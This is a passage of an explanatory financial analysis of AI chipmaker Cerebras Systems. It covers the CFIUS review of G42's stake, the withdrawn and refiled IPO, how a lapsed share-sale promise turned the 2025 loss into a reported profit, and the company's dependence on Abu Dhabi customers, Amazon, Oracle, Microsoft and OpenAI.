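SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025) described CFIUS approval as necessary for the IPO. Approval was probably necessary in practice but not legally required. The August draft included terms that would apply if approval was "still pending following the completion of this offering", so Cerebras had at least considered going public before receiving it.

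New shareholders would not have known what they were buying. Cerebras and G42 had agreed that if the government blocked G42's purchase, they would look for a "suitable economic solution" that would give G42 the same financial result without the shares. They had not discussed what form it might take, according to *Risk Factors*. It could have cost other shareholders a substantial amount, since $335 million of shares and a further option were at stake. A blocked deal might also have damaged relations with G42, which provided most of Cerebras's revenue.

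In October 2024, Reuters reported that Cerebras would probably postpone the offering, according to XM. The change of president in January 2025 seems to have caused further delay. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters in March that Cerebras's executives were waiting for the review to finish and for the Trump administration to fill key posts, according to SiliconANGLE. In February, President Trump had announced a faster route for foreign investment but tighter limits on money from China, and G42's history made it unclear which part would matter more.

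Cerebras announced on March 31, 2025, that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). In a LinkedIn post, Andrew Feldman, the chief executive and a co-founder, thanked Trump and the leaders of G42 and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

The company's wording could mean either a formal approval or a decision that the purchase didn't need one. EnterpriseAM reported in April that the investment was going ahead because G42 would take non-voting shares, which made clearance unnecessary. The switch to non-voting shares was six months old by then, so if that was what satisfied CFIUS, the committee took a long time to accept it.

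### Why Cerebras withdrew after the review ended

Cerebras filed to withdraw its IPO on October 3, 2025, and at first gave no reason. Feldman later admitted that not giving one was a mistake, Newsio reported. In a statement that SiliconANGLE (2025) published, the company explained that the S-1 "had become stale and no longer reflected the current state of our business". It added that 2024 revenue had been a record, that 2025 was on track for another, and that the inference business was growing exponentially. Feldman wrote that Cerebras still wanted to go public and would file again with new accounts and a new description of its strategy.

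The filing was too out of date to use for selling shares. Cerebras had not updated it since September 2024, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025), so its latest accounts ended 15 months before the withdrawal. They covered none of the period in which Cerebras had offered inference as a cloud service.

But a company can update an S-1 by filing an amendment, as Cerebras did several times in 2026, so the need to update its accounts doesn't explain why it withdrew the first filing. One advantage of starting again was that Cerebras could prepare the new version as a confidential draft, which it submitted in December 2025.

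The private funding probably explains the timing better. Cerebras had hoped to raise at most $1 billion in the IPO, and it had now raised $1.1 billion privately, at about the valuation it had wanted. Feldman denied that the company had come to prefer private money, telling CNBC before the withdrawal, "I don't think this is an indication of a preference" (quoted in Newsio's *AI chipmaker Cerebras withdraws IPO*, 2025). That may well be true, since Cerebras filed again within three months, but the money still allowed it to wait until it had better results to show.

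The security review contributed to the failure by delaying the offering. Without it, Cerebras might have sold shares in late 2024, while the accounts were still recent. The review can't have been the immediate cause, because it had been over for six months when the attempt failed.

Dependence on G42 would have made the shares harder to sell, but it is a weaker explanation for the withdrawal. Cerebras filed again before it had diversified, with G42 and a related university still accounting for most of its 2025 revenue. The contract with OpenAI offered a large new source of income, but Cerebras signed it two months after withdrawing.

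TechCentral.ie's *AI chipmaker Cerebras makes second attempt at Nasdaq flotation* (2026) gives as another reason that Cerebras wanted time to improve its financial reporting and planning. Cerebras disclosed in its 2024 filing that it had too few people with the expertise to check its accounts and apply accounting rules, and that its controls over IT systems were inadequate. However, it still had material weaknesses in its controls when it went public in 2026, so fixing them can't have been a condition for trying again.

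### The private rounds that replaced the IPO

The $1.1 billion Series G round of September 2025 valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion. That figure includes the new money, as Bloomberg Law noted, so investors valued the existing business at $7.0 billion. G42's purchase in 2021 had implied a value of about $4 billion for the whole company. Cerebras planned to spend the new money on chip and packaging design and on more US data centers. It was already building about six to hold thousands of CS-3 machines.

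In February 2026, Cerebras announced that it had raised another $1 billion from private investors in its Series H round. The round valued the company at about $23 billion, nearly triple its valuation a little over four months earlier. The biggest change in between was the OpenAI contract.

The failed IPO turned out well for existing shareholders. Raising $1 billion at a valuation of $8 billion would have meant selling about 12.5% of the company. In its Series H round, Cerebras raised the same amount by selling about 4.3%. Series H and the round before it raised a total of $2.1 billion, more than twice the most Cerebras had hoped to raise in 2024.

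### Export licences for the UAE

The end of the CFIUS review settled whether G42 could own part of Cerebras, but a different agency decides whether Cerebras can ship machines to G42. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips and can require a licence for each destination. In October 2023 it updated its licensing rules for exports of certain chips and other items, including components of Cerebras's machines, to several groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE.

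Cerebras had a licence to export its CS-2 machines to G42 in the UAE, according to *Risk Factors*. The licence was of limited use by September 2024, because Cerebras had stopped selling the CS-2 and replaced it with the CS-3. The filing mentions no equivalent licence for the CS-3.

Cerebras had not needed an export licence so far, because every machine G42 bought was either installed in the United States or planned for installation there. Customers abroad can use these machines over the internet, so Cerebras could earn most of its revenue from Abu Dhabi while reporting that export rules had not hurt its business there.

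The government could close that route by regulating remote use as well. BIS had moved in that direction in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and that some report when a foreigner used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Cerebras warned in the 2024 filing that such rules might restrict its customer base. It also warned that BIS could refuse a licence, take too long over one or attach conditions that a customer would not accept.

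In the 2026 prospectus, Cerebras warns that any adverse change in the laws or regulations that apply to G42, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) or the UAE would hurt its business. MBZUAI, also in Abu Dhabi, had by then replaced G42 as the largest customer, so the company was about as exposed to US policy on the UAE as before. The risk could grow as Cerebras expands abroad. At the time of the IPO, it had data centers in the United States and Canada and was preparing to open others elsewhere.

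### The two filings compared

Cerebras's largest customer changed between the two filings, but both customers were in Abu Dhabi. The 2024 valuation in the table is the one Cerebras reportedly hoped for, and the 2026 valuation is the one private investors had most recently agreed to.

| | September 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the last full year | $78.7 million (2023) | $510.0 million (2025) |
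| Largest customer | G42, 83% of 2023 revenue | MBZUAI, 62% of 2025 revenue |
| Main product | Machines for training and inference, with a new inference cloud | Still mostly machines, but with fast inference as the main case to investors |
| Valuation | Up to $8 billion | About $23 billion |
| CFIUS | Reviewing G42's share purchase | Issues resolved in March 2025, according to Cerebras |
| Exports to the UAE | Licence for the discontinued CS-2; G42's machines in the US | Changes in law affecting the UAE or its customers remain a risk |

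## Did Cerebras become profitable in 2025?

Cerebras reported a profit for 2025, but its business lost more money than it had the year before. Revenue rose 76%, from $290.3 million to $510.0 million, and a net loss of $481.6 million turned into net income of $237.8 million. The change from loss to profit came entirely from a planned share purchase by G42 that never went through. Cerebras had promised to sell shares to G42 and other investors at a fixed price. It recorded a $401.3 million loss on that promise in 2024 and a $363.3 million gain when the rest of the promise lapsed in 2025. Without those two entries, Cerebras would have lost $80.3 million in 2024 and $125.5 million in 2025.

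### From revenue to net income

The audited accounts in the prospectus give the following figures, in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 290.3 | 510.0 |
| Cost of revenue | −167.5 | −310.9 |
| **Gross profit** | 122.7 | 199.1 |
| Research and development | −158.2 | −243.3 |
| Sales and marketing | −21.0 | −70.6 |
| General and administrative | −45.0 | −31.0 |
| **Operating loss** | −101.4 | −145.9 |
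| Promise to sell shares | −401.3 | 363.3 |
| Interest, dividends and other items | 23.0 | 27.4 |
| Income tax | −1.9 | −7.1 |
| **Net income (loss)** | −481.6 | 237.8 |

Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of revenue, which is what Cerebras spends on making the machines it sells and running the services it rents out. Gross profit has to cover operating expenses. In 2025 gross profit rose by $76.3 million, but operating expenses rose by $120.8 million, so the operating loss grew by $44.4 million.

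Research and development accounted for most of the extra spending, mainly because Cerebras hired more people. Sales and marketing costs more than tripled as the company promoted its new inference cloud. Administrative costs fell, but only because Cerebras spent less on lawyers and on settling lawsuits. Without that saving, the operating loss would have grown by about $58 million.

The accounts combine the gain on the share promise with interest, dividends and small items as "other income", which came to $390.7 million in 2025. Adding that to the operating loss gives a profit before tax of $244.9 million. Cerebras owed $7.1 million in tax on it, about 3%.

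### How a promise to sell shares became a profit

Accountants call this kind of promise a forward contract. Suppose a bakery agrees to sell an investor 100 new shares at $10 each within the next two years. The shares are worth $10 when they sign, so the promise initially costs the bakery nothing. By the end of the first year, the shares are worth $25. The bakery now has to sell $2,500 worth of shares for $1,000, so it records a $1,500 liability and a $1,500 loss. In the second year, the investor lets the deadline pass without buying. The liability disappears and the bakery records a $1,500 gain, although it has received no money and its bread sales haven't increased.

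Cerebras made a promise like this in May 2024, when it agreed to sell preferred shares to G42 and other investors at $14.66 each. Holders could demand their money back in certain events that Cerebras could not fully control, such as a takeover, so it had to treat the promise as a liability and revalue it at every reporting date.

At the end of 2024, Cerebras estimated that the shares were worth $30.56 each. G42 had still not bought its 22,851,296 shares, so the liability was:

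22,851,296 × ($30.56 − $14.66) = $363.3 million

The other $37.9 million of the 2024 loss came from an investor who did buy shares. Cerebras valued them at $27.02 each when the purchase was completed in September.

Cerebras recorded $296.9 million of the 2024 loss in the third quarter, which ended on the day it first filed publicly for an IPO. Its shares had no market price, so it estimated their value by weighting several possible outcomes, including a stock market listing. The approaching IPO probably raised the estimate, which would have increased the loss.

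The promise ended because of the security review. Early in 2025, Cerebras and G42 agreed in principle to remove G42 from the share agreement and to sign a new one for non-voting shares if G42 still wanted to buy. They also agreed to drop the prices and volumes from G42's commitment to buy $1.43 billion of products and services. On that basis, CFIUS allowed them to withdraw their notice on March 27, 2025. Four days later, Cerebras announced that it had resolved all open issues. It had permission to withdraw the notice, but the accounts mention no formal approval of the purchase.

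G42 did not complete the purchase by the April 15 deadline, and the two companies never signed the new agreement. Cerebras removed the $363.3 million liability from its books and recorded it as income in the second quarter. It later ended both G42's option to buy discounted shares and the purchase commitment.

Cerebras received no cash from this gain, and it went without the $335 million that G42 would have paid. But the end of the promise helped the other shareholders, because Cerebras no longer had to sell shares for less than half their estimated value. In September 2025 it began selling preferred shares to other investors at about $36.23 each. At that price, as many shares as it had set aside for G42 would have brought in about $828 million. This benefit came from the rising value of the company's shares, so it isn't evidence that selling machines or computing time had become profitable.

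The quarterly figures for 2025, which are unaudited, make the effect of the gain easy to see. They are again in millions of dollars.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 99.5 | 103.3 | 135.7 | 171.4 |
| Gross profit | 41.6 | 32.1 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| Operating loss | −28.5 | −57.2 | −26.5 | −33.7 |
| Net income (loss) | −23.9 | 309.5 | −22.2 | −25.6 |
| Net loss without the gain | −23.9 | −53.8 | −22.2 | −25.6 |

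Cerebras reported a profit only in the second quarter, which also had the largest operating loss. The gain can't recur in this form because the promise no longer exists and all the preferred shares became ordinary shares at the IPO.

### How much the business lost

Cerebras discloses the effect of the gain. In several places, its prospectus shows the official profit beside a "non-GAAP" result, meaning one that departs from US accounting rules (GAAP). To calculate this result, Cerebras removes the effect of the share promise and adds back stock-based compensation, the cost of paying staff in shares and options. The figures are in millions of dollars.

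| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Net income (loss) under GAAP | −481.6 | 237.8 |
| Remove the share promise | +401.3 | −363.3 |
| **Loss without the share promise** | −80.3 | −125.5 |
| Add back stock-based compensation | +58.6 | +49.8 |
| **Non-GAAP net loss** | −21.8 | −75.7 |

By the company's own measure, the loss more than tripled. Cerebras made non-GAAP profits of $2.4 million and $4.4 million in the second and third quarters of 2024, but it made a loss in every quarter of 2025.

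There is a strong case for removing the share promise, since it had nothing to do with running the business. Stock-based compensation is harder to dismiss, because engineers who receive shares would presumably want more salary without them, and the new shares leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Cerebras argues that it is a non-cash charge unrelated to the company's core performance, but some of the cost was in cash. In 2025, Cerebras spent $49.3 million to cancel and settle staff options in a tender offer, which is an offer to buy back shares or options. The $125.5 million loss is therefore a better measure of the year than the $75.7 million loss.

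Even $125.5 million is probably too low, because it leaves out most of the cost of restricted stock units. These are shares that staff earn by staying with the company, usually for four years. Cerebras staff could collect them only after an IPO, another kind of listing or a sale of the company. Under accounting rules, Cerebras could not treat such an event as probable until it happened, so it recorded almost no cost for these units in 2024 or 2025.

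If the IPO had happened on the last day of 2025, Cerebras would have had to record a charge of $150.5 million at once. Staff had earned part of that in earlier years, so adding the whole amount to the 2025 loss would be wrong. By the time of the IPO, Cerebras expected a $370.9 million charge in the second quarter of 2026 for work staff had done or would finish by the end of June.

### Why some reports gave the profit as $87.9 million

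The $87.9 million in some April press reports is the ordinary shareholders' part of the profit. Cerebras had an average of 53.6 million ordinary shares during 2025, plus preferred shares equivalent to another 91.5 million. The ordinary shares made up 37% of the total, so 37% of the profit went to them.

SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2026) called the smaller figure, $87.9 million, a profit. DIGITIMES Asia's *Cerebras revives IPO bid as AI boom fuels growth and high-profile partnerships* quoted both figures, attributing the smaller to Bloomberg and the larger, $237.8 million, to TechCrunch.

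Reports that used $87.9 million for 2025 generally gave the 2024 loss as about $485 million instead of $481.6 million. The two figures are much closer for 2024 than for 2025 because preferred shareholders had a claim on profits but did not share in losses. Ordinary shareholders therefore bore the whole 2024 loss, plus a $3.2 million adjustment for new preferred shares.

Both profit figures include the gain, which matters more than the choice between them. Tom's Hardware explained this and called the reported income misleading. TechCentral.ie gave the $87.9 million without mentioning the gain, and credited the year's success partly to a diversified customer base. The business would have lost money without the gain, so new customers can't explain the profit.

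The two figures stopped differing when the preferred shares converted to common stock. Cerebras reported 2025 earnings of $1.64 per common share. The prospectus also gives a figure of $0.48 a share, calculated as if the conversion had already happened and Cerebras had recorded the $150.5 million expense for restricted stock units. That lower figure still includes the gain.

### The cash customers paid in advance

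Operating cash flow, the cash that a company's day-to-day business brings in or uses up, is often a good check on reported profit. It excludes the gain on the share promise because no cash changed hands. Cerebras's operations brought in $452.0 million in 2024, when the company reported a large loss, and used $10.1 million in 2025, when it reported a profit.

Neither figure is a good guide to the business, because customers paid for many of the machines long before they received them. Cerebras's customer deposits rose from zero to $640.3 million during 2024. Without that money, its operations would have used $188.3 million that year. In 2025 Cerebras delivered some of the machines and recorded the revenue, but much of the cash had already arrived, and deposits fell by $285.9 million to $354.5 million.

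Taking the two years together removes most of this distortion. Operations brought in $441.9 million over the two years. Deposits that Cerebras still held against future deliveries contributed $354.5 million, and an increase in deferred revenue, which is money billed for products and services not yet delivered, contributed about $148 million. Without these two sources, operations would have used about $60 million.

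Cerebras's cash flow in 2025 also improved because customers' unpaid bills fell by $87.0 million and inventories fell by $63.3 million. The company can't repeat these reductions every year.

Cerebras has to order wafers and parts months before a sale, so taking payment in advance allowed it to expand with less money from investors. But the advance payments also gave a few customers a large claim on the company's cash. If a customer does not follow a deposit with purchase orders, it can demand back the part of the deposit that Cerebras has not yet paid to suppliers. At the end of 2025, $228.7 million of Cerebras's $930.4 million in cash was restricted to certain uses, mainly fulfilling customers' contracts.

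Operating cash flow also leaves out spending on buildings and equipment. Cerebras spent $382.7 million on these in 2025, mostly on machines for its own cloud, up from $23.4 million in 2024. With that spending included, the business used $392.8 million in cash in 2025. The $1.1 billion from private investors covered that, and Cerebras ended the year with about $1.3 billion in cash and short-term investments. It was in no danger of running out of money soon, but it relied on investors to pay for its growth.

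Cerebras had recorded little of its equipment spending as an expense by then. It spreads the cost of data center equipment over three to five years, and its total depreciation charge for 2025 was only $34.5 million. That charge will be much larger in future years.

### How reliable are the accounts?

Cerebras disclosed material weaknesses in its prospectus and listed four areas affected by a shortage of accounting expertise: revenue recognition, inventory, data center assets and share administration. Mistakes in the first three could change reported revenue, the cost of machines or depreciation, and therefore the operating loss. Mistakes in share administration could change the reported cost of staff shares or the number of shares.

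Another weakness was that the company had not properly separated duties in its IT systems. Companies normally separate duties so that, for example, the person who enters a payment can't also approve it, which makes errors and fraud easier to catch.

None of this means the published figures are wrong. BDO audited the 2024 accounts and KPMG audited those for 2025, and each concluded that the accounts it audited were fair in all material respects. The operating loss was $145.9 million, so an error would have to be very large to change the main conclusion.

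The estimated share value used for the share promise at the end of 2024 matters even less, because an error in it cancels out over 2024 and 2025. If a share was worth $25 instead of $30.56, the 2024 loss and the 2025 gain were both overstated by $127 million. The combined net loss for the two years is $243.8 million either way.

BDO signed its opinion on the 2024 accounts on September 18, 2025, almost nine months after the year ended and 15 days before Cerebras withdrew its first IPO filing. The weak controls may have contributed to the delay. The delay would help explain why Cerebras left such old accounts in that filing.

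Cerebras has been hiring accountants and adding controls. It can't declare the weaknesses fixed until those controls have worked for some time and passed management's tests. The prospectus gives no date for this.

### The growth behind the losses

Although the profit was misleading, the revenue growth was real. Revenue rose in every quarter of 2025, and year-over-year growth sped up from 49% in the first quarter to 110% in the fourth. None of this growth came from the share promise, which Cerebras recorded well below revenue on its income statement.

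Cerebras's gross profit rose 62% in 2025. It would have shrunk if the company had increased its revenue by charging customers less than it spent on serving them. Cerebras kept 39 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs, down from 42 cents in 2024, mostly because of the data centers for its new cloud.

Much of the operating loss came from spending that Cerebras chose to increase. If it had kept research and marketing at their 2024 levels and still achieved the same sales, the loss would have been about $11 million. That assumption is generous because some of the marketing presumably produced sales. A chip company that stopped increasing its research would also risk falling behind Nvidia. Still, the calculation suggests that the existing business was fairly close to breaking even. The operating loss also fell from 34.9% of revenue to 28.6%.

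The case is weaker on whether the growth could last. Hardware sales rose mainly because of demand from a single customer, MBZUAI. Cerebras also began deducting the value of customer warrants from revenue in 2026, so the deduction did not reduce its 2025 revenue. It had given customers the warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price, in December 2025 and recorded $152.4 million for them. It subtracts that amount from revenue as it delivers the related products and services.

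Cerebras warned in the prospectus that gross profit would fall in the near term while it rushed to open data centers, and that its losses might continue. It had a net loss of $14 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss*. In the second quarter, when the charge for restricted stock units was due, Cerebras (2026) reported an operating loss of 2.65 times its revenue. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) put the third-quarter loss at $0.67 a share, much of it from $155.1 million of stock-based compensation.

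## Who pays Cerebras?

Most of Cerebras's revenue growth in 2025 came from Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI, an AI university, provided 62% of the company's revenue that year, and the technology group G42 provided another 24%. In 2024, G42 alone had provided 85%. Cerebras has since signed contracts with OpenAI, Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, but these had barely begun to bring in revenue by the IPO.

### Two customers or one?

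The table combines annual percentages from Cerebras's prospectus with figures from its first quarterly report. That report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), identifies the two largest customers only as "Customer A" and "Customer B". Customer A is almost certainly MBZUAI, because Cerebras reports the same share of its unpaid bills, 78%, for each at the end of 2025. Customer B is almost certainly G42, because Cerebras describes A and B as related to each other, as it does MBZUAI and G42. Amounts are in millions of dollars and, except for OpenAI's, are calculated from the percentages.

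| | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 247 (85%) | 122 (24%) | 64 (64%) | 21 (11%) |
| MBZUAI | not given | 316 (62%) | 24 (24%) | 122 (63%) |
| OpenAI contract | – | – | – | 17 (9%) |
| Everyone else | 44 (15%) | 71 (14%) | 12 (12%) | 33 (17%) |

G42 was still Cerebras's main customer in the first quarter of 2025, but over the rest of the year it provided only about 14% of revenue, while MBZUAI provided about 71%.

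Cerebras says that the two customers are "related parties with respect to each other" under ASC 850, an American accounting standard. Under this standard, parties can be related if one controls the other, if the same owner controls both, or if one has enough influence over the other to stop it from fully pursuing its own interests. Cerebras doesn't say which of these ties applies. The label describes only the customers' relationship with each other, although G42 also owns Cerebras shares.

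For an investor, this makes the two customers more like one, because a change in US policy toward the United Arab Emirates or a decision in Abu Dhabi to spend less on AI could affect both. If they are counted as one, Cerebras's main source of revenue provided 85% of the total in 2024 and 86% in 2025.

### Had the customer base diversified?

G42 and MBZUAI together accounted for a slightly larger share of Cerebras's revenue in 2025 than in 2024, although Asplund wrote in *Cerebras vs Nvidia* that the company was diversifying its revenue by selling inference over the cloud. Revenue from the two grew by about 78%, while revenue from all other customers grew by about 64%.

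The accounts also break down revenue by region, but they assign it to the place where Cerebras bills the customer, so the figures could wrongly suggest that the company was expanding abroad. According to Stock Analysis' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)* (2026), US revenue fell from $282.7 million in 2024 to $187.6 million in 2025, while revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from $7.6 million to $322.2 million. Cerebras must have billed G42 mostly in the United States in 2024, since G42's purchases that year were more than 30 times the total for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The $316 million from MBZUAI would account for nearly all of that region's revenue in 2025.

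Cerebras also says in the prospectus that its top ten customers increased their combined spending by about 80% within 12 months of their first purchases. Two of the ten provided 86% of the company's revenue, so we can learn little about the other eight from the combined figure.

The evidence of diversification is better for early 2026. The two Abu Dhabi customers' share of revenue fell to 74% in the first quarter, from 88% a year earlier. OpenAI accounted for part of the change, but revenue from the remaining customers also nearly tripled, to about $33 million. An unnamed customer, not one of the Abu Dhabi two, owed Cerebras about $20 million at the end of March.

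In April, Tom's Hardware expected the OpenAI and Amazon agreements to diversify Cerebras's revenue, while TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) said that customer concentration remained unaddressed. Both may be right, because Cerebras should come to depend much less on Abu Dhabi but could still depend on OpenAI, which accounts for most of its revenue under contract.

### Paying before delivery

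At the end of 2025, MBZUAI accounted for 77.9% of Cerebras's accounts receivable, the bills that customers had not yet paid, but this was only about $39 million out of $50.4 million. A year earlier, G42 had owed about $125 million, or 91% of a larger total.

Money mostly moved the other way. Cerebras held $354.5 million in customer deposits at the end of 2025, seven times what customers owed it.

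Customer deposits were large enough to pay for most of Cerebras's production. At the end of 2024, they were about three times the cost of making the hardware sold in 2025, and during 2025 they fell by the equivalent of 80% of that year's hardware revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, Cerebras sold another $110.6 million of hardware, yet deposits rose slightly to $368.4 million, so customers were still paying ahead.

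The balance sheet doesn't name the depositors. G42 and MBZUAI probably paid most of the deposits, because they bought most of the machines. G42 accounted for 97% of hardware revenue in the first half of 2024, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*.

The main risk from these customers was therefore that they would stop ordering, which would have cost Cerebras both revenue and a source of finance. Cerebras could still lose the revenue, but the financing risk has been much smaller since the IPO, which raised $6.2 billion after fees and expenses.

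### G42's nearly free shares

In December 2025, Cerebras gave G42 a warrant to buy 1,857,516 shares at one cent each. In April 2026, it gave G42 another for 1,655,975 shares at the same price. Both were fully vested, so G42 could use them immediately. It used the first in January 2026 and the second in April.

G42 paid about $35,000 in total for 3,513,491 shares, or 1.6% of the company as of June. Cerebras valued the warrants at $301.8 million when it issued them. The shares were worth $650 million at the IPO price, a month after the second warrant, and about $350 million at the end of November, when the share price was just under $100.

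G42 seems to have kept all of its non-voting Class N shares at least until mid-June. These shares normally become ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them. On June 17 there were 3,682,000 Class N shares, exactly the number Cerebras had issued to G42 and a Canadian data center landlord.

The warrants are in effect a discount, which Cerebras will deduct from revenue on the related sales until as late as October 2031. Its size depends on how much G42 buys. If G42 kept buying at its 2025 rate until then, it would spend about $700 million, and the discount would be more than 40%. If the related sales include those to MBZUAI, the discount would be much smaller.

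The shares may also have helped to make up for G42's right to buy 22.9 million shares at $14.66, which lapsed in 2025. That right would have been worth about $1.5 billion at the value Cerebras used for the December warrant, and the two warrants together gave G42 about a fifth of that. Cerebras's accounting doesn't describe the warrants as compensation, so this is only a possible motive.

### The Amazon agreement

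Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, signed a term sheet with Cerebras in March 2026. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before the full contract, and often most of it is not binding. In this one, AWS committed to an initial lease of several years, and the terms on pricing, exclusivity, minimum capacity and some other protections for AWS were also binding. Cerebras also had to issue AWS a warrant to buy up to 2,696,678 shares at $100 each.

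These terms favored AWS. Cerebras had to make the minimum capacity available, but the lease was the only purchase that the prospectus describes as binding on AWS. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* noted that neither company gave the deal's value when they announced it.

AWS plans to use the machines in two ways. In the first, CS-3s alone run open models and Amazon's Nova models. In the second, according to Verdict, servers with Amazon-designed Trainium AI chips process the prompt and send the results over Amazon's network to a CS-3, which generates the answer.

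Cerebras (2026) claims that pairing its machines with Trainium provides five times as much high-speed token capacity in the same amount of hardware. If the only change were that Trainium processed the prompts, a wafer would previously have had to spend at least four fifths of its time on prompts to gain that much. That is plausible for coding assistants, which read long files before writing a few lines, but unlikely for short questions.

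Amazon's exclusive rights are probably narrow. Amazon (2026) said that the split service would be available only through Bedrock, its platform for renting AI models. But Cerebras later made agreements with two of Amazon's main cloud rivals, so Amazon can't have exclusive rights to all of Cerebras's machines. The December collaboration with NVIDIA also separates prompt processing from answer generation, which suggests that Amazon's rights cover only the pairing with Trainium, or that they have expired or changed.

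Cerebras and AWS signed a full commercial agreement on June 19, five weeks after the IPO, and Cerebras issued the warrant the same day. A tenth of it, 269,668 shares, vested immediately. The rest vests in stages if Amazon's payments reach certain thresholds within five years, and AWS has until June 2033 to use the warrant. If another company takes over Cerebras, at least 60% of the warrant vests regardless of what Amazon has spent.

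This warrant is much less generous than G42's. Amazon has to spend money with Cerebras before most of the shares become available, then pay $100 for each one. On June 22, with the shares at $224.43, the vested part was worth about $34 million if exercised immediately. By the end of November the price was slightly below $100, so exercising the warrant would have lost money. The next day, the shares reached $126.11 after the Nvidia announcement, according to Inquisitr.

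### Oracle, Microsoft and the smaller customers

Oracle will run Cerebras machines in its data centers from 2027, according to Dina's *Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027* (2026). The announcement came in late October. ServerNews' *В Oracle Cloud Infrastructure появятся ускорители Cerebras* (2026) says the service is for AI labs, large companies and developers, and that the partnership includes clusters dedicated to individual customers. Neither report gives the number of machines or the value of the deal.

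In the same month, Oracle also agreed to deploy inference chips from SambaNova, a smaller rival of Cerebras (*SambaNova and Oracle Collaborate to Bring High-Performance Inference to Oracle Cloud Infrastructure*, 2026). The Cerebras agreement would be stronger evidence that Oracle prefers wafer-scale chips if Cerebras were the only specialist it had chosen.

Even less is known about the Microsoft agreement, which Cerebras announced with its third-quarter results on November 12. Feldman told CNBC that the companies signed it in October and that it should start bringing in revenue in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

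Many smaller customers rent computing power from Cerebras's cloud. They include the makers of the AI coding tools Windsurf and Devin, according to Asplund. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) also named the security company CrowdStrike and the chipmaker AMD among its "customers and partners". AMD also invested in Cerebras in the February 2026 funding round, according to Sacra.

These customers make Cerebras less dependent on any one buyer, but the revenue from them is less secure. Cerebras warns that many current or potential users of its inference cloud are startups that need a lot of capital and may fail. They also tend to pay by use or sign fairly short contracts.

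### Are the new deals too small?

Cerebras has valued its OpenAI contract at more than $20 billion but hasn't given comparable figures for the cloud companies. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reported concerns that the Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft deals were all rather small. He noted that Cerebras's backlog, or contracted revenue not yet earned, had risen only from $25 billion in August to $26 billion at the end of the third quarter.

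That increase does not include the Microsoft deal, which the companies signed in October, after the quarter ended. The Oracle deal, announced in late October, may be missing for the same reason. The backlog at the end of December should be the first to include both.

The concern is better supported for Amazon. The backlog rose from $25.0 billion at the end of March to $25.4 billion in the second-quarter results, which cover the period when AWS signed its full contract. The March figure may already have included the initial lease, and the increase is net of revenue earned during the quarter. Still, a firm commitment anywhere near the size of OpenAI's would have raised the backlog by far more.

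In November, Feldman reportedly told analysts that long waits and high prices for GPUs were creating an opening for Cerebras's hardware, and that the company was considering ways to finance growing demand. This did not directly answer the concern. The prospectus addresses it more directly, at least in Amazon's case, by saying that AWS could provide a significant share of revenue if it expands its purchases and leases as planned.

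Small first orders would be normal for cloud companies trying an unfamiliar kind of machine. The Amazon warrant gives AWS a reason to buy more if the share price stays above $100, but AWS has no disclosed obligation to do so, and Oracle and Microsoft have disclosed no amounts. For now, OpenAI's contract is the only one known to be large enough to replace the revenue from Abu Dhabi.

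## What did OpenAI agree to buy, and what did it get in return?

In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, in a deal that Cerebras values at more than $20 billion. OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1 billion to help build the capacity. Besides the capacity, OpenAI got the right to buy up to 33,445,026 Cerebras shares for a total of $334. Those shares would have been worth about $3.5 billion on December 4, 2026. OpenAI has to buy far more than 750 megawatts to get them all, but it has probably earned about 10 million of them already.

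### What OpenAI has to pay for

The companies' contract, the Master Relationship Agreement (MRA), measures capacity by the electrical power the machines need, as is usual for large data centers. A WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts could run at most 30,000 of them, and fewer if the figure includes cooling and other equipment. According to Huxiu's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), a Chinese article, Cerebras has to deliver roughly ten times as many machines between 2026 and 2028 as it had shipped in its whole history.

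Cerebras expects to deliver the capacity in tranches. Claw Times, a technology news site, gives the schedule as 250 megawatts a year from 2026 to 2028. OpenAI takes each tranche for three or four years and can extend that to up to five. Capacity that arrives at the end of 2028 could therefore bring in money until the end of 2033.

The commitment is "take-or-pay", so OpenAI must pay for the capacity Cerebras delivers even if that capacity goes unused. OpenAI also reimburses Cerebras for certain data center costs. If the fees come to $20 billion and each tranche runs for three or four years, the full 750 megawatts would bring Cerebras about $5.0 to $6.7 billion a year, or 10 to 13 times its 2025 revenue.

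OpenAI has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, for delivery by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. It also has some choice over whether Cerebras supplies the capacity as hardware or as a cloud service. That choice affects when Cerebras records the revenue, because it normally records revenue from hardware on delivery but spreads revenue from a cloud service over the years of the contract.

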